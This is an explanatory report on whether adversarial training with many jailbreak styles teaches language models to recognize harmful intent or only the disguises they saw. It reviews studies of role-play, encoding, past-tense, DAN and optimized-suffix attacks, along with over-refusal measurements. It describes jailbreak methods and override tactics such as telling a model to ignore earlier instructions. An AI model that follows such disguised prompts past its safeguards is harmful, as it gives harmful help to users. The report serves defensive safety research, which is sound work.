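# Whether diverse adversarial training teaches harmful intent or only memorized attack styles

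## What does it mean to learn harmful intent rather than an attack style?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text but has no settled policy about what to answer. Developers then use post-training to make the model follow instructions and decline some of them. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and its examples are mostly plainly worded requests.

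A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse such requests complies. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after the release of ChatGPT, and developers responded by training their models on them, a method called adversarial training. Developers find prompts on which the model misbehaves, train it to behave well on them, and repeat the process. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a position paper from Google DeepMind, calls adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks but warns that it is "not a silver bullet" on its own.

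How well adversarial training protects a model against new attacks depends on what the model learns from the training examples. It may learn to recognize harmful requests however someone phrases them, or it may learn to recognize only the attack styles in those examples.

### One request in three disguises

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates its attacks with a deliberately mild harmful request, which asks what tools someone needs to cut down a stop sign. If a model refuses, a user could ask for a film scene in which a character tells a friend how he cut one down. The user could also encode the question in Base64, a standard scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits that people can't read at a glance, or ask which tools vandals used on stop signs decades ago. These three prompts look very different, but a full answer to any of them would list much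 the same tools.

The harmful intent of a disguised request is what the request would bring about if the model answered it, however it is worded. The term does not describe the user's state of mind, since a screenwriter may really want the scene for a film. The attack style is the form of the disguise, and styles that work in a similar way make up an attack family, such as role-play, persuasion or encoding. There are many styles. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) compiled a library of 29 in *ARMOR*, a method that trains a model to reason about disguises before it answers. They range from appeals to a noble cause to requests inside a data format.

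Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, put the same distinction into symbols. They treat a prompt X as a function of a goal G, what the user asks for, and a framing F, how the user asks for it. The goal determines a reward r and a penalty b, each a list of considerations, and the framing determines the weights ω(F) on those considerations. The model complies when the weighted sum ω(F)·(r − b) exceeds a threshold. On this account, a jailbreak raises the sum above the threshold by changing only the weights. The formula is a conceptual account borrowed from the psychology of framing, not a measurement of what happens inside a model. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, similarly call jailbreaking a failure of invariance, because the model's behaviour changes with the surface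 of the prompt even though the intent stays fixed.

A prompt's goal can't be completely separated from its framing. Farzam and colleagues point out that some goals don't fit some framings, because the prompt has to remain coherent. The framing can also make the answer less useful. A character in a film scene may wave a saw about without saying anything useful, which raises the question of what should count as a successful attack.

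### Measuring an attack, and training on many

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends on how the answers are judged and how many tries the attacker gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when another language model graded whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. The researchers then read 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

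The number of attempts matters just as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single attempt therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack is no better. Two success rates are comparable only if they use the same judge and allow the same number of attempts.

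Diverse adversarial training is refusal training that includes jailbreaks in many attack styles. A training set can vary the attack style without varying the harmful request, and vice versa. *TRIDENT* (2025), a method for generating such training data, distinguishes the two. In one of its comparisons, the training sets contain the same requests but differ in their range of jailbreak methods, so any difference in safety can come only from the methods.

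To test whether such training generalizes beyond its examples, researchers use held-out styles, which are attack styles left out of training and used only for testing. They also check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused to write any film scene would fully resist the film-scene jailbreak but be useless to screenwriters.

### Why disguises worked in the first place

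Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023, and traced their failures to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later work on jailbreaks still uses both terms.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict. Some attacks tell the model to begin its reply with an eager phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and is then unlikely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. On 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, this worked against GPT-4 22% of the time. With a neutral greeting in place of the eager phrase, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for requests without any disguise. So the attack depended on the eager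 wording, as it should if the explanation is right.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training never covered. Base64 is the clearest case. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few or no encoded requests. In an attack that encoded both question and answer, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it mostly could not understand the same prompts, and 91% of its responses were unclear. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, which they called safety-capability parity.

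Under mismatched generalization, the model follows a harmful request without treating it as harmful, so better recognition would help. Under competing objectives, however, the model might recognize the harm and still comply because something else in the prompt outweighs its tendency to refuse.

One result in the paper looks very much like learned protection against one attack style and no others. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack against it failed. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play form. Attacks in other styles did succeed. The best single attack worked on 84% of requests, and at least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests. This is one model from 2023, and its training had to be inferred from outside Anthropic.

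### Three accounts of what the training leaves behind

On an optimistic view, which this report calls the harmful-intent view, Claude v1.3 had seen too few attack styles. If all the jailbreaks in training use role-play, a model can get every example right with a shortcut, a rule based on a surface feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. If training also includes encodings, persuasion and changes of tense, no single surface feature covers all the attacks. The model would need a separate rule for each style, whereas one rule about harm would cover them all. Developers can remove the remaining shortcuts by adding benign contrast examples, which are harmless requests written in the same attack styles, with helpful answers as their training targets. If film scenes appear in both the requests the model should refuse and those it should answer, a film scene no longer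 predicts which response is right. On this view, with enough variety among both the attacks and the benign examples, harmfulness is the only feature left that the attacks share, so the model learns it.

Zhao and colleagues say ARMOR's robustness comes from detecting the hidden intent "rather than from memorizing specific jailbreak strategies". To test this, they removed three of their 29 styles from training (coded language, role-play and structured formats, together about a fifth of the jailbreak examples) and retrained. Attacks in the missing styles then succeeded 2% to 4% of the time, compared with 29% to 44% for Qwen-2.5, the model they had started from. However, some similar styles stayed in the training set. One of them grants the model permission to break rules, which is similar to asking it to play a character who has no rules.

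The attack-style view starts from that weakness and holds that training protects only against attacks close to the styles it covered. A network with enough capacity can fit the training data equally well with many narrow rules as with one broad rule. Harm is also less visible in a prompt than a screenplay format is, because the model has to work out what the prompt asks before it can tell whether answering would do damage. Practice at recognising harmful requests in fiction may not help it recognise them in a cipher. Attackers also look for styles that the training missed, and on this view new styles never run out. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares the problem to computer security. Bloggers can produce working jailbreaks with few resources, while defences take substantial effort and carry over poorly to other types of attack, and fixing one hole doesn't guarantee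 protection against the next.

Filters that screen prompts for jailbreaks provide some evidence of this. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that detectors performed poorly against attacks newer than their training data, but that universal jailbreaks, which work with any request attached, changed slowly enough for regularly updated detectors to keep up. A detector can learn either harm or attack styles, as can a model trained to refuse, though the two are different systems. Even Zhao and colleagues concede that it is "nearly impossible to know all jailbreak strategies", which is why ARMOR can consult a list of styles that its developers update after training.

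A model may already recognize harm before adversarial training, though both views are based on the assumption that the training has to build this recognition. Web text is full of crime reports, warnings and moral argument, and a model that predicts such text well has probably learned to tell a request for help with vandalism from one for help with gardening. On this "prior-recognition" view, safety training only connects the existing recognition to refusal.

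The evidence for this comes from models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a prompt. These numbers encode what the model has computed about the text so far. A direction is a fixed pattern across them, and the strength of that pattern can track a property of the prompt or control something the model does, such as refusing. Researchers often look for such properties with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

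Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in 18 base models and their post-trained versions. The probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make it easier to detect. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training strengthened a later step that pushes the output towards refusal words when the prompt is harmful. The connection between harmfulness and refusal also partly exists before post-training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models with no safety training refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that base models became much safer when the researchers started their replies with the first words of a refusal.

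A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so as evidence that a model has learned harmful intent, a probe's success is weaker than it sounds. How well a model recognizes harm before safety training also depends on its pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) built safety measures into pretraining and cut its base model's attack success rate from 44% to 11%.

The three views lead to different expectations:

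| View | Held-out styles | Harmless requests in attack styles | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent: variety teaches the model to recognize harm | Refusal carries over, and carries further as training covers more styles | The model answers them | Training creates or sharpens a harmfulness signal that also responds to new disguises |
| Attack style: the model learns the disguises it saw | Refusal carries over to similar styles and fades with distance | The model refuses many of them, above all in styles it trained on | Signals follow the style, so harmful and harmless prompts in one style look alike |
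| Prior recognition: training connects existing recognition to refusal | Refusal carries over wherever the base model can recognize harm, even after little variety | The model answers them, unless it already mistook them for harmful | Harmfulness is readable before safety training; mainly the link to refusal changes |

The first two columns need to be read together, because a model can score perfectly on held-out styles by refusing anything that looks odd. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, measures both how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, some of which are written as jailbreaks.

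The harmful-intent view and the prior-recognition view are harder to tell apart from behaviour alone, since both predict that refusal will carry over to new attack styles and that harmless requests will still get answers. They differ on how much variety matters. If the model already recognizes harm, training on plain requests and a handful of disguises should provide most of the protection, and a fiftieth style should add little. If the model needs variety to learn that recognition, protection should keep growing with the number of styles. Examining the base model could also help distinguish the two views, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives some reason to think that recognizing harm and refusing it are distinct steps.

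Different views may also hold for different styles. A base model has read thousands of film scripts but probably very little about vandalism in Base64, so it may need no training to recognize the request to vandalize the stop sign in a screenplay, but a lot of training to recognize it in Base64.

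## Why does refusing the training attacks not show which was learned?

After adversarial training, a model usually refuses almost all of the jailbreaks in its training set, whether it has learned to recognize harm or only attack styles. The difference shows only on prompts unlike the training examples, so which tests are useful depends on what the training set left out.

### Four kinds of request

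Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 requests. In 100 of them, a film scene disguises a harmful request, as in the stop-sign example, and the model learns to refuse. The other 100 are plain, harmless questions, such as how to repaint a fence, and the model learns to answer. The rules "refuse what is harmful" and "refuse what is disguised" both get all 200 right, because every harmful request in the set is disguised and every harmless one is plain.

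If a rule can depend only on whether a request is harmful and whether it is disguised, there are four kinds of request and 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The training set fixes the response to two of the four kinds, which leaves four rules with a perfect score:

| Rule | Disguised harmful (in training) | Plain harmless (in training) | Plain harmful | Disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is harmful | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
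| Refuse what is disguised | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Refuse what is harmful or disguised | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse only what is both | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |

Now the developer adds 100 plain harmful requests for the model to refuse. "Refuse what is disguised" and "refuse only what is both harmful and disguised" get all of them wrong, so each falls to 200 out of 300. "Refuse what is harmful or disguised" keeps a perfect score until the developer adds benign contrast examples. With 100 harmless film scenes for the model to answer, this rule scores 300 out of 400, and "refuse what is harmful" is the only one of the four rules that still fits every example.

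The developer also needs the plain harmful requests. If the developer had added only the harmless film scenes, the training data would still have fit the rule "refuse only requests that are both harmful and written as film scenes", and a model that followed this rule would answer any undisguised harmful request. A chatbot that already refuses plain harmful requests is unlikely to learn this rule, but a base model could.

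Some published training sets resemble the 200-request example. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to refuse rewritten harmful questions and adds benign questions so that it does not refuse everything. The model can still get every example right by detecting signs of rewriting, unless some of the benign questions are rewritten in the same way.

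A model can also learn to treat a style as a cue to answer. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on examples in one style made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks in that style. The paper's remedy was to add a small amount of safety data in the same style, which supplies the harmful requests missing from the fine-tuning data.

### A rule that survives all four

A film scene and a cipher have little in common as disguises, so a model could learn to undo only the disguises used in training, judge the plain request underneath, and take every other prompt at face value. After training on film scenes, it would refuse to help with the stop sign and answer the harmless scenes, getting all 400 examples right. But if someone sent the stop-sign request in Base64, the model would find no scene to strip away and nothing that looked harmful, so it would answer.

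More film scenes would not expose this rule, whether harmful or harmless. Only a held-out style can, tested with both harmful and harmless requests.

Such a model partly fits both the harmful-intent view and the attack-style view. It detects harmful intent, but only behind disguises it has learned to remove. Training on more attack styles might only increase the number of disguises it can remove.

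There is some direct evidence that models can learn different things from the same safety data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small base models of 1 billion parameters the same safety training, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models that came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their post-training examples. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, with a different random starting point and data order.

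Part of that 0.811 comes from prompts on which almost every model does well or badly. For a subset of the prompts, the researchers could subtract the average strength of each jailbreak template and the average difficulty of each request. The gap between the two kinds of pair then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So the separately pretrained models differed most in which combinations of template and request got through. These models are tiny by current standards, and the differences may partly reflect what each could understand. Still, if the safety data had taught them all the same rule about harm, they should have agreed more closely.

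### The WildJailbreak ablation

The best-known experiment with all four kinds of request comes from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced a training set called WildJailbreak. Working from logs of real chatbot conversations, the researchers read about 200 jailbreaks and named 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search some 16,850 prompts for more. After they merged tactics with similar definitions, about 5,700 remained.

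GPT-4 also wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble harmful requests on the surface. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote both kinds with randomly drawn tactics. Filters removed rewrites that strayed off topic or had the wrong level of risk, leaving 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. The training target for a disguised harmful request was the refusal to its plain version.

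The researchers trained the Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 general instruction examples, from which they had filtered out refusals, together with different parts of WildJailbreak. Because the general examples are mostly ordinary requests, every mixture contained plain harmless ones. The results were as follows, with lower figures better in every column:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused | DAN attacks that succeeded |
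|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, many of which ask the model to play an AI without rules. The researchers combined these with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

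The model trained only on disguised harmful requests corresponds to the 200-request example. It answered only 1.0% of the disguised harmful requests in the test set, but it also refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests and answered about a third of the plain harmful ones, down from 59.1% before training. The rule "refuse what is disguised" would produce both errors. The model didn't follow that rule strictly, though, since it answered some disguised harmless requests and training made it answer fewer plain harmful ones. It seems to have learned a good deal about style and something about harm.

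The results for the other mixtures also largely matched the four-cell example. Adding plain harmful requests fixed most of the errors on those requests, but the model still refused 54.4% of disguised harmless ones. Adding disguised harmless requests instead cut that refusal rate to 2.8%, but the model still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. Only the model trained on all four types did well in every column.

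More surprisingly, adding the disguised harmless requests lowered the success rate of DAN attacks from 44.3% to 16.0%. Those requests only taught the model to answer, which could have made it easier to jailbreak. One explanation is that the first model relied on signs of WildJailbreak's own rewriting, which many DAN prompts lacked. Once those signs also appeared in requests the model should answer, it would have had to attend to what the prompt asked for, and this would have carried over to DAN. The harmful-intent view predicts this drop, which is the experiment's strongest support for that view.

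But the mixtures may have differed in size. The full one contained 50,000 examples of each type. If the researchers made the others by leaving types out, the mixture of disguised harmful and harmless requests had twice as many safety examples as the one with only disguised harmful requests. They also ran a second series with fixed totals, adding between 2,000 and 60,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones. With 60,000 added, DAN attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time after training on plain data only, 10.7% after disguised data only and 14.3% after all four types. So the advantage of disguised data over plain data does not come from the number of examples.

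The second series had no mixture with only harmful requests, so it allows only an indirect check on the contrast examples. With 10,000 disguised requests, about half of them harmless, the DAN rate was already down to 26.3%, well below the 44.3% for disguised harmful requests alone. A difference in size is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit of the contrast examples.

A bigger problem is that DAN was not a held-out style. The researchers named 35 tactics by hand, including playing an evil bot, contrasting a good bot with a bad one, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Their example of another tactic, ordering the model to comply, mentions DAN by name. A model that undoes known disguises could therefore do well on DAN too.

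The contrast examples may also have left smaller shortcuts in place. In the paper's lists of the most common three-word phrases, "I want you" appears about two and a half times as often in disguised harmful requests as in disguised harmless ones, relative to the size of each part of the data, while "imagine you are" is nearly twice as common in the harmless ones. Neither phrase reliably predicts the right response, but a network can combine many weak cues. The harmless test prompts came from the same rewriting process as the training data, so the low refusal rate of 1.6% on them doesn't rule out such shortcuts.

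The experiment shows convincingly that a model with a high refusal rate on the training styles can be refusing based on style, and that benign contrast examples can largely correct this. It doesn't show how well the corrected model would handle an unfamiliar disguise. It also doesn't separate the effect of more attack styles from the effect of more examples. TRIDENT's comparison of jailbreak methods comes closer to separating them.

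### A partial replication on newer models

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison on two models that already had safety training, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each and kept those that sometimes produced a harmful response. They then trained each model on the hardest half of these requests, about 1,200, using one of its own safe responses to each as the target.

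On the 8B model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test set fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusal of disguised harmless requests rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusal of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. The same amount of training on plain harmless requests had a much smaller effect, so the disguised harmful examples caused most of the increase. The 3B model ended up refusing 90.0% of disguised harmless requests.

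When Gupta and colleagues alternated the harmful examples with an equal number of benign contrast examples, the 8B model refused 49.0% of disguised harmless requests. When they used a random half of the harmful requests instead of the hardest half, it refused 30.0%. The correction was much weaker than on Llama 2, where refusals fell from 54.8% to 2.8%. The newer models were trained on far fewer examples, without a large set of general instructions mixed in, and already refused some harmless requests before training. Any of these could explain the difference.

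The contrast examples also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest requests and from 3.1% to 7.9% with the random half. The over-refusal result from 2024 holds on newer models, but this experiment gives no sign that contrast examples also improve resistance to jailbreaks. It had no equivalent of the DAN test, where that benefit had appeared.

### Which tests can tell the rules apart?

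The weakest useful test puts new harmful requests into attack styles from training. Han and colleagues, for example, trained on jailbreak versions of 100 HarmBench requests and tested on another 100 in the same format. A model that had memorized particular requests would fail this test, but one that refuses by style would pass. WildJailbreak's test set is slightly harder because synonyms replace some common phrases, but its tactics come from the same collection as the training data.

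Even this test works only if the requests vary. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. It points out that one public attack set repeats the same request with different suffixes, so a detector could do well on it by recognizing that one request. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests and also tested the requests without the suffixes, which helps show whether a detector reacts to the request or the suffix.

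New wordings of a known style are a harder test because they can catch a model that relies on particular phrases or on the habits of the system that generated its training data. The DAN test, one such test, showed that the model trained only on disguised harmful requests was much weaker than its 1.0% on WildJailbreak suggested. New wordings can't catch a model that has learned to undo that style of disguise in general.

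To tell whether a model learned to recognize harmful intent or only memorized attack styles, researchers need to leave an entire attack family out of training. Removing individual styles may not be enough, since similar ones can stay in the training set, as happened with ARMOR. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, groups attacks by the mechanism they use to get past a model's safety controls, which is a sensible basis for deciding what to leave out. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) uses different groups, training its defence separately on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks found by automated optimization.

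Attacks from an "unseen family" can still be less new than the label suggests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one family at a time when training a detector for prompts that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the missing family. But the four families were attack collections from different sources that all had the same aim, so the detector may have learned most of what it needed for the fourth from the other three.

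Whether a test counts as held-out also depends on the model's training data. *ReSI* (2026) trains on WildJailbreak and labels its test set "in-distribution", while *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses the same benchmark to measure robustness to out-of-distribution attacks. Both descriptions can be right. Developers rarely publish their safety training data, even when they release the model, so outsiders often can't tell which attacks a commercial model was trained on. MLCommons keeps its attack set secret, which stops developers from training on the exact prompts. But it draws the attacks from published work and user submissions, so a model may well have been trained on the same styles.

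*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests to check for over-refusal. These requests are most informative when the model did not train on such examples, because a low refusal rate then can't come from learning to answer that kind of prompt.

An adaptive attack, which the attacker develops against the particular model, is the hardest test to pass. Fixed attacks can miss a model's weak points, as Chang and colleagues showed with 91 jailbreak templates. When they compared pairs of models pretrained separately on the same data, the same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. An attacker who searches for the best template for each model will therefore do better than one who reuses the best template from another model.

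A successful adaptive attack may not show what the model learned. The attacker may have found a disguise that hid the harm from the model, or the model may have recognized the harm and complied because of competing objectives. A test on a held-out attack family, with both harmful and harmless requests, is easier to pass but gives better evidence of whether the model has learned to recognize harm.

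## Does training on more attack styles protect against styles left out?

Suppose a developer trains one model to refuse harmful requests written as film scenes, and another to refuse them as film scenes, ciphers and translations. Both are then given the stop-sign request, rephrased as a question about the past, and the second model refuses more often. The variety may have taught it to look for harm, but there are other possible explanations. It may have trained on more examples or stronger attacks, one of its training styles may resemble the test style, or it may refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. None of the main experiments on variety rules out all of these other explanations.

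### The same requests in one style or in six

The ablation in *TRIDENT* comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers had a language model write plain harmful requests while playing many characters, then disguised the requests in six ways: putting them into a cipher, embedding them in program code, translating them into a less common language, changing them to the past tense, phrasing them as a persona would, and applying ReNeLLM, an attack that combines paraphrase, misspelling and changes of structure. GPT-4o-mini wrote a safe answer to each request.

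For the ablation, they took one sample of requests and made three training sets from it, in the past tense only, in ReNeLLM only, and in a mix of the six methods. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each set and tested it on harmful requests from seven collections. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack succeeded only if the answer got a 5. The success rates were as follows:

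| Test requests | Before training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Mix of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, disguised with personas | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| XSTest, in the past tense | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| SC-Safety (in Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |

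The largest gain is on AdvBench, where the mix cut the success rate to 9% and past-tense training did not help. But only the mix contained persona disguises, so this row mostly shows that training on a style helps a model resist that style.

DAN and JailbreakV are better tests of transfer because their attacks come from outside the TRIDENT pipeline. The mix beat ReNeLLM alone by 6 percentage points on DAN and 5 on JailbreakV, a reduction of a little over a fifth, compared with three quarters on the persona test. DAN is not fully held out, though, since many of its prompts ask the model to play a character. The paper also gives only one figure per model, with no margin of error, so a 5-point gap could partly be chance.

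A single style provided most of the protection on these two tests. Training on ReNeLLM alone lowered the DAN rate from 49% to 26%, and the full mix lowered it to 20%. This fits the prior-recognition view, under which extra styles should add little. The persona test fits that view less well, because past-tense training should also have helped there if the view were right. *TRIDENT* attributes the transfer to similarities among jailbreak tactics, which is closer to the attack-style view.

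Persona disguises were not especially hard to defend against, either. In the paper's main comparison, the researchers trained the same model on 3,000 requests from AART, a dataset built without these jailbreak methods, and only 15% of persona-disguised requests succeeded. The requests were different, so the comparison is loose, but training on one disguise seems to have left the model more vulnerable to another than training on none.

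### Variety or stronger attacks?

The mix also contained stronger attacks. For the mix, the researchers picked one of the six methods at random for each request and used the disguised version only if it got past the defences of Llama 3.1 8B. They don't mention filtering the single-style sets this way.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the filter mattered a great deal. Used alone against the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, each of the six methods succeeded between 5% and 11% of the time, or about 8% on average. The mix succeeded 31% of the time. *TRIDENT* attributes this to combining the methods. But each disguised request in the mix uses only one method, so a random mix should succeed about 8% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from keeping the attacks that worked.

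This could also explain why, in the ablation, the mix did better than past-tense training even on past-tense requests (3% against 12%), although it must have contained far fewer past-tense examples. The model may have learned something from the other five methods that also helped with past-tense requests, or the mix may have had harder examples to learn from.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, give some reason to think that the strength of training attacks matters on its own. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as models that sort spam from legitimate email, and adversarially trained ones with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their attacks add a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to an email to make the classifier mislabel it. The simplest attack tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG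 (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to improve the string one token at a time. BEAST builds its string token by token and keeps the most promising candidates.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mix of attacked and ordinary text. They then tested it against attacks it had not trained on.

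Training on random strings gave only limited protection against GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use simpler heuristics to identify attacks, so seeing many emails with unexpected endings is enough to help them, while larger models would need more sophisticated attacks to learn from. The researchers did not examine the models' internals to check this. Small models also had more room for easy gains, because almost every attack on them succeeded before the training.

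Protection transferred much better from strong attacks to weaker ones. Training against GCG also made classifiers of every size more robust to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their robustness against GCG itself. Protection also carried over to a stronger version of GCG. The researchers trained against GCG with up to 64 optimization steps and tested with 128, and models of every size kept getting more robust to it as training went on.

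In these experiments, robustness to a new attack depended heavily on how strong the training attacks were, even when every attack took the same form. A fair test of variety in jailbreaks would therefore need to match the success rates of the training attacks as well as the requests, but the TRIDENT ablation matched only the requests.

### How far does protection reach?

All the attacks so far put their string at the end of the email. Howe and colleagues also moved GCG's string to 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected, but the researchers ran this test only once because of its cost.

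The spam classifiers could already distinguish spam from legitimate email with at least 98% accuracy on ordinary messages, and adversarial training usually left that accuracy unchanged or improved it. Yet what they learned about attacks still depended on where the string appeared. If chat models behave the same way, a model could recognize harm in plain requests, train on many disguises, and still fail when a familiar disguise takes a slightly different form. However, a nonsense string in an email is very different from a film scene about vandalism, and the better transfer in larger models suggests that the problem may shrink as models grow.

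In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied transfer between attacks that are more like the jailbreaks people use. Their defence was a filter that reads each prompt before the chat model answers it. They chose six attack strategies, including ciphers, requests nested inside another task, and conversations that move gradually towards a harmful subject. The filter's developers could see only one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 prompts in the same style as each example, with various harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an existing safety classifier, on these prompts and ordinary questions from chatbot users.

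Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on new requests that used the same six strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants of those strategies. One variant used Morse code instead of the Caesar cipher or numeric character codes in the training examples. Another nested the request in a paragraph instead of a table or a program.

A 15-fold reduction on unseen variants is impressive after one example of each strategy, but every variant belonged to a strategy in the training set. The experiment therefore shows generalization within attack families, not to new ones. The filter's harmless training questions were ordinary, so it could have learned to block anything that looks encoded, as in the 200-request example. Its harmless test questions came from the same source, so they wouldn't reveal such a rule.

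A much simpler defence in the same study shows that a defence can score well on familiar attacks without any access to meaning. The researchers had a language model write regular expressions, which are search patterns that match particular sequences of characters. After one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the fine-tuned filter did. The filter must therefore have learned something more general than the exact wording, though that could still be a general idea of what a cipher looks like.

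### More examples or more varied ones?

Peng and colleagues also controlled for the number of examples. In one condition, they used no imitations and repeated the original examples until the training set was as large as the one with 1,000 imitations per strategy. Attacks then succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar strategies and their variants, compared with about 1.3% with the imitations. Since both sets were the same size, the improvement must come from the content of the examples.

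The imitations varied the requests and the wording but used the same six strategies. This is good evidence that variety within a style helps, but such variety could help even a model that learns only styles.

In one comparison, training on more attack styles did not consistently give better protection. *TRIDENT* compared its own dataset, built with six attack methods, with WildJailbreak, which drew on thousands of tactics, using 3,000 harmful requests from each. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 14% of the persona-disguised requests after training on WildJailbreak and 9% after training on TRIDENT. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 7% with WildJailbreak and 9% with TRIDENT.

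The same comparison on another model, Gemma 7B, suggests that the results depend on how similar the training and test styles are. On persona-disguised requests, attacks succeeded 31% of the time after training on TRIDENT and 71% after training on WildJailbreak. On JailbreakV, which neither dataset was built to match, the rates were 24% and 26%. But TRIDENT also did much better on StrongREJECT, at 18% against 49%, so similarity in style can't fully explain the differences.

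These figures suggest that using more styles helps little by itself, at least with 3,000 training examples. They don't show that six styles are as good as thousands, because the two datasets contain different requests and the counts depend on how finely styles are divided. A "tactic" in WildJailbreak can be as small as a polite tone, while one TRIDENT method such as ReNeLLM combines several changes.

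### Letting a model search for the attacks

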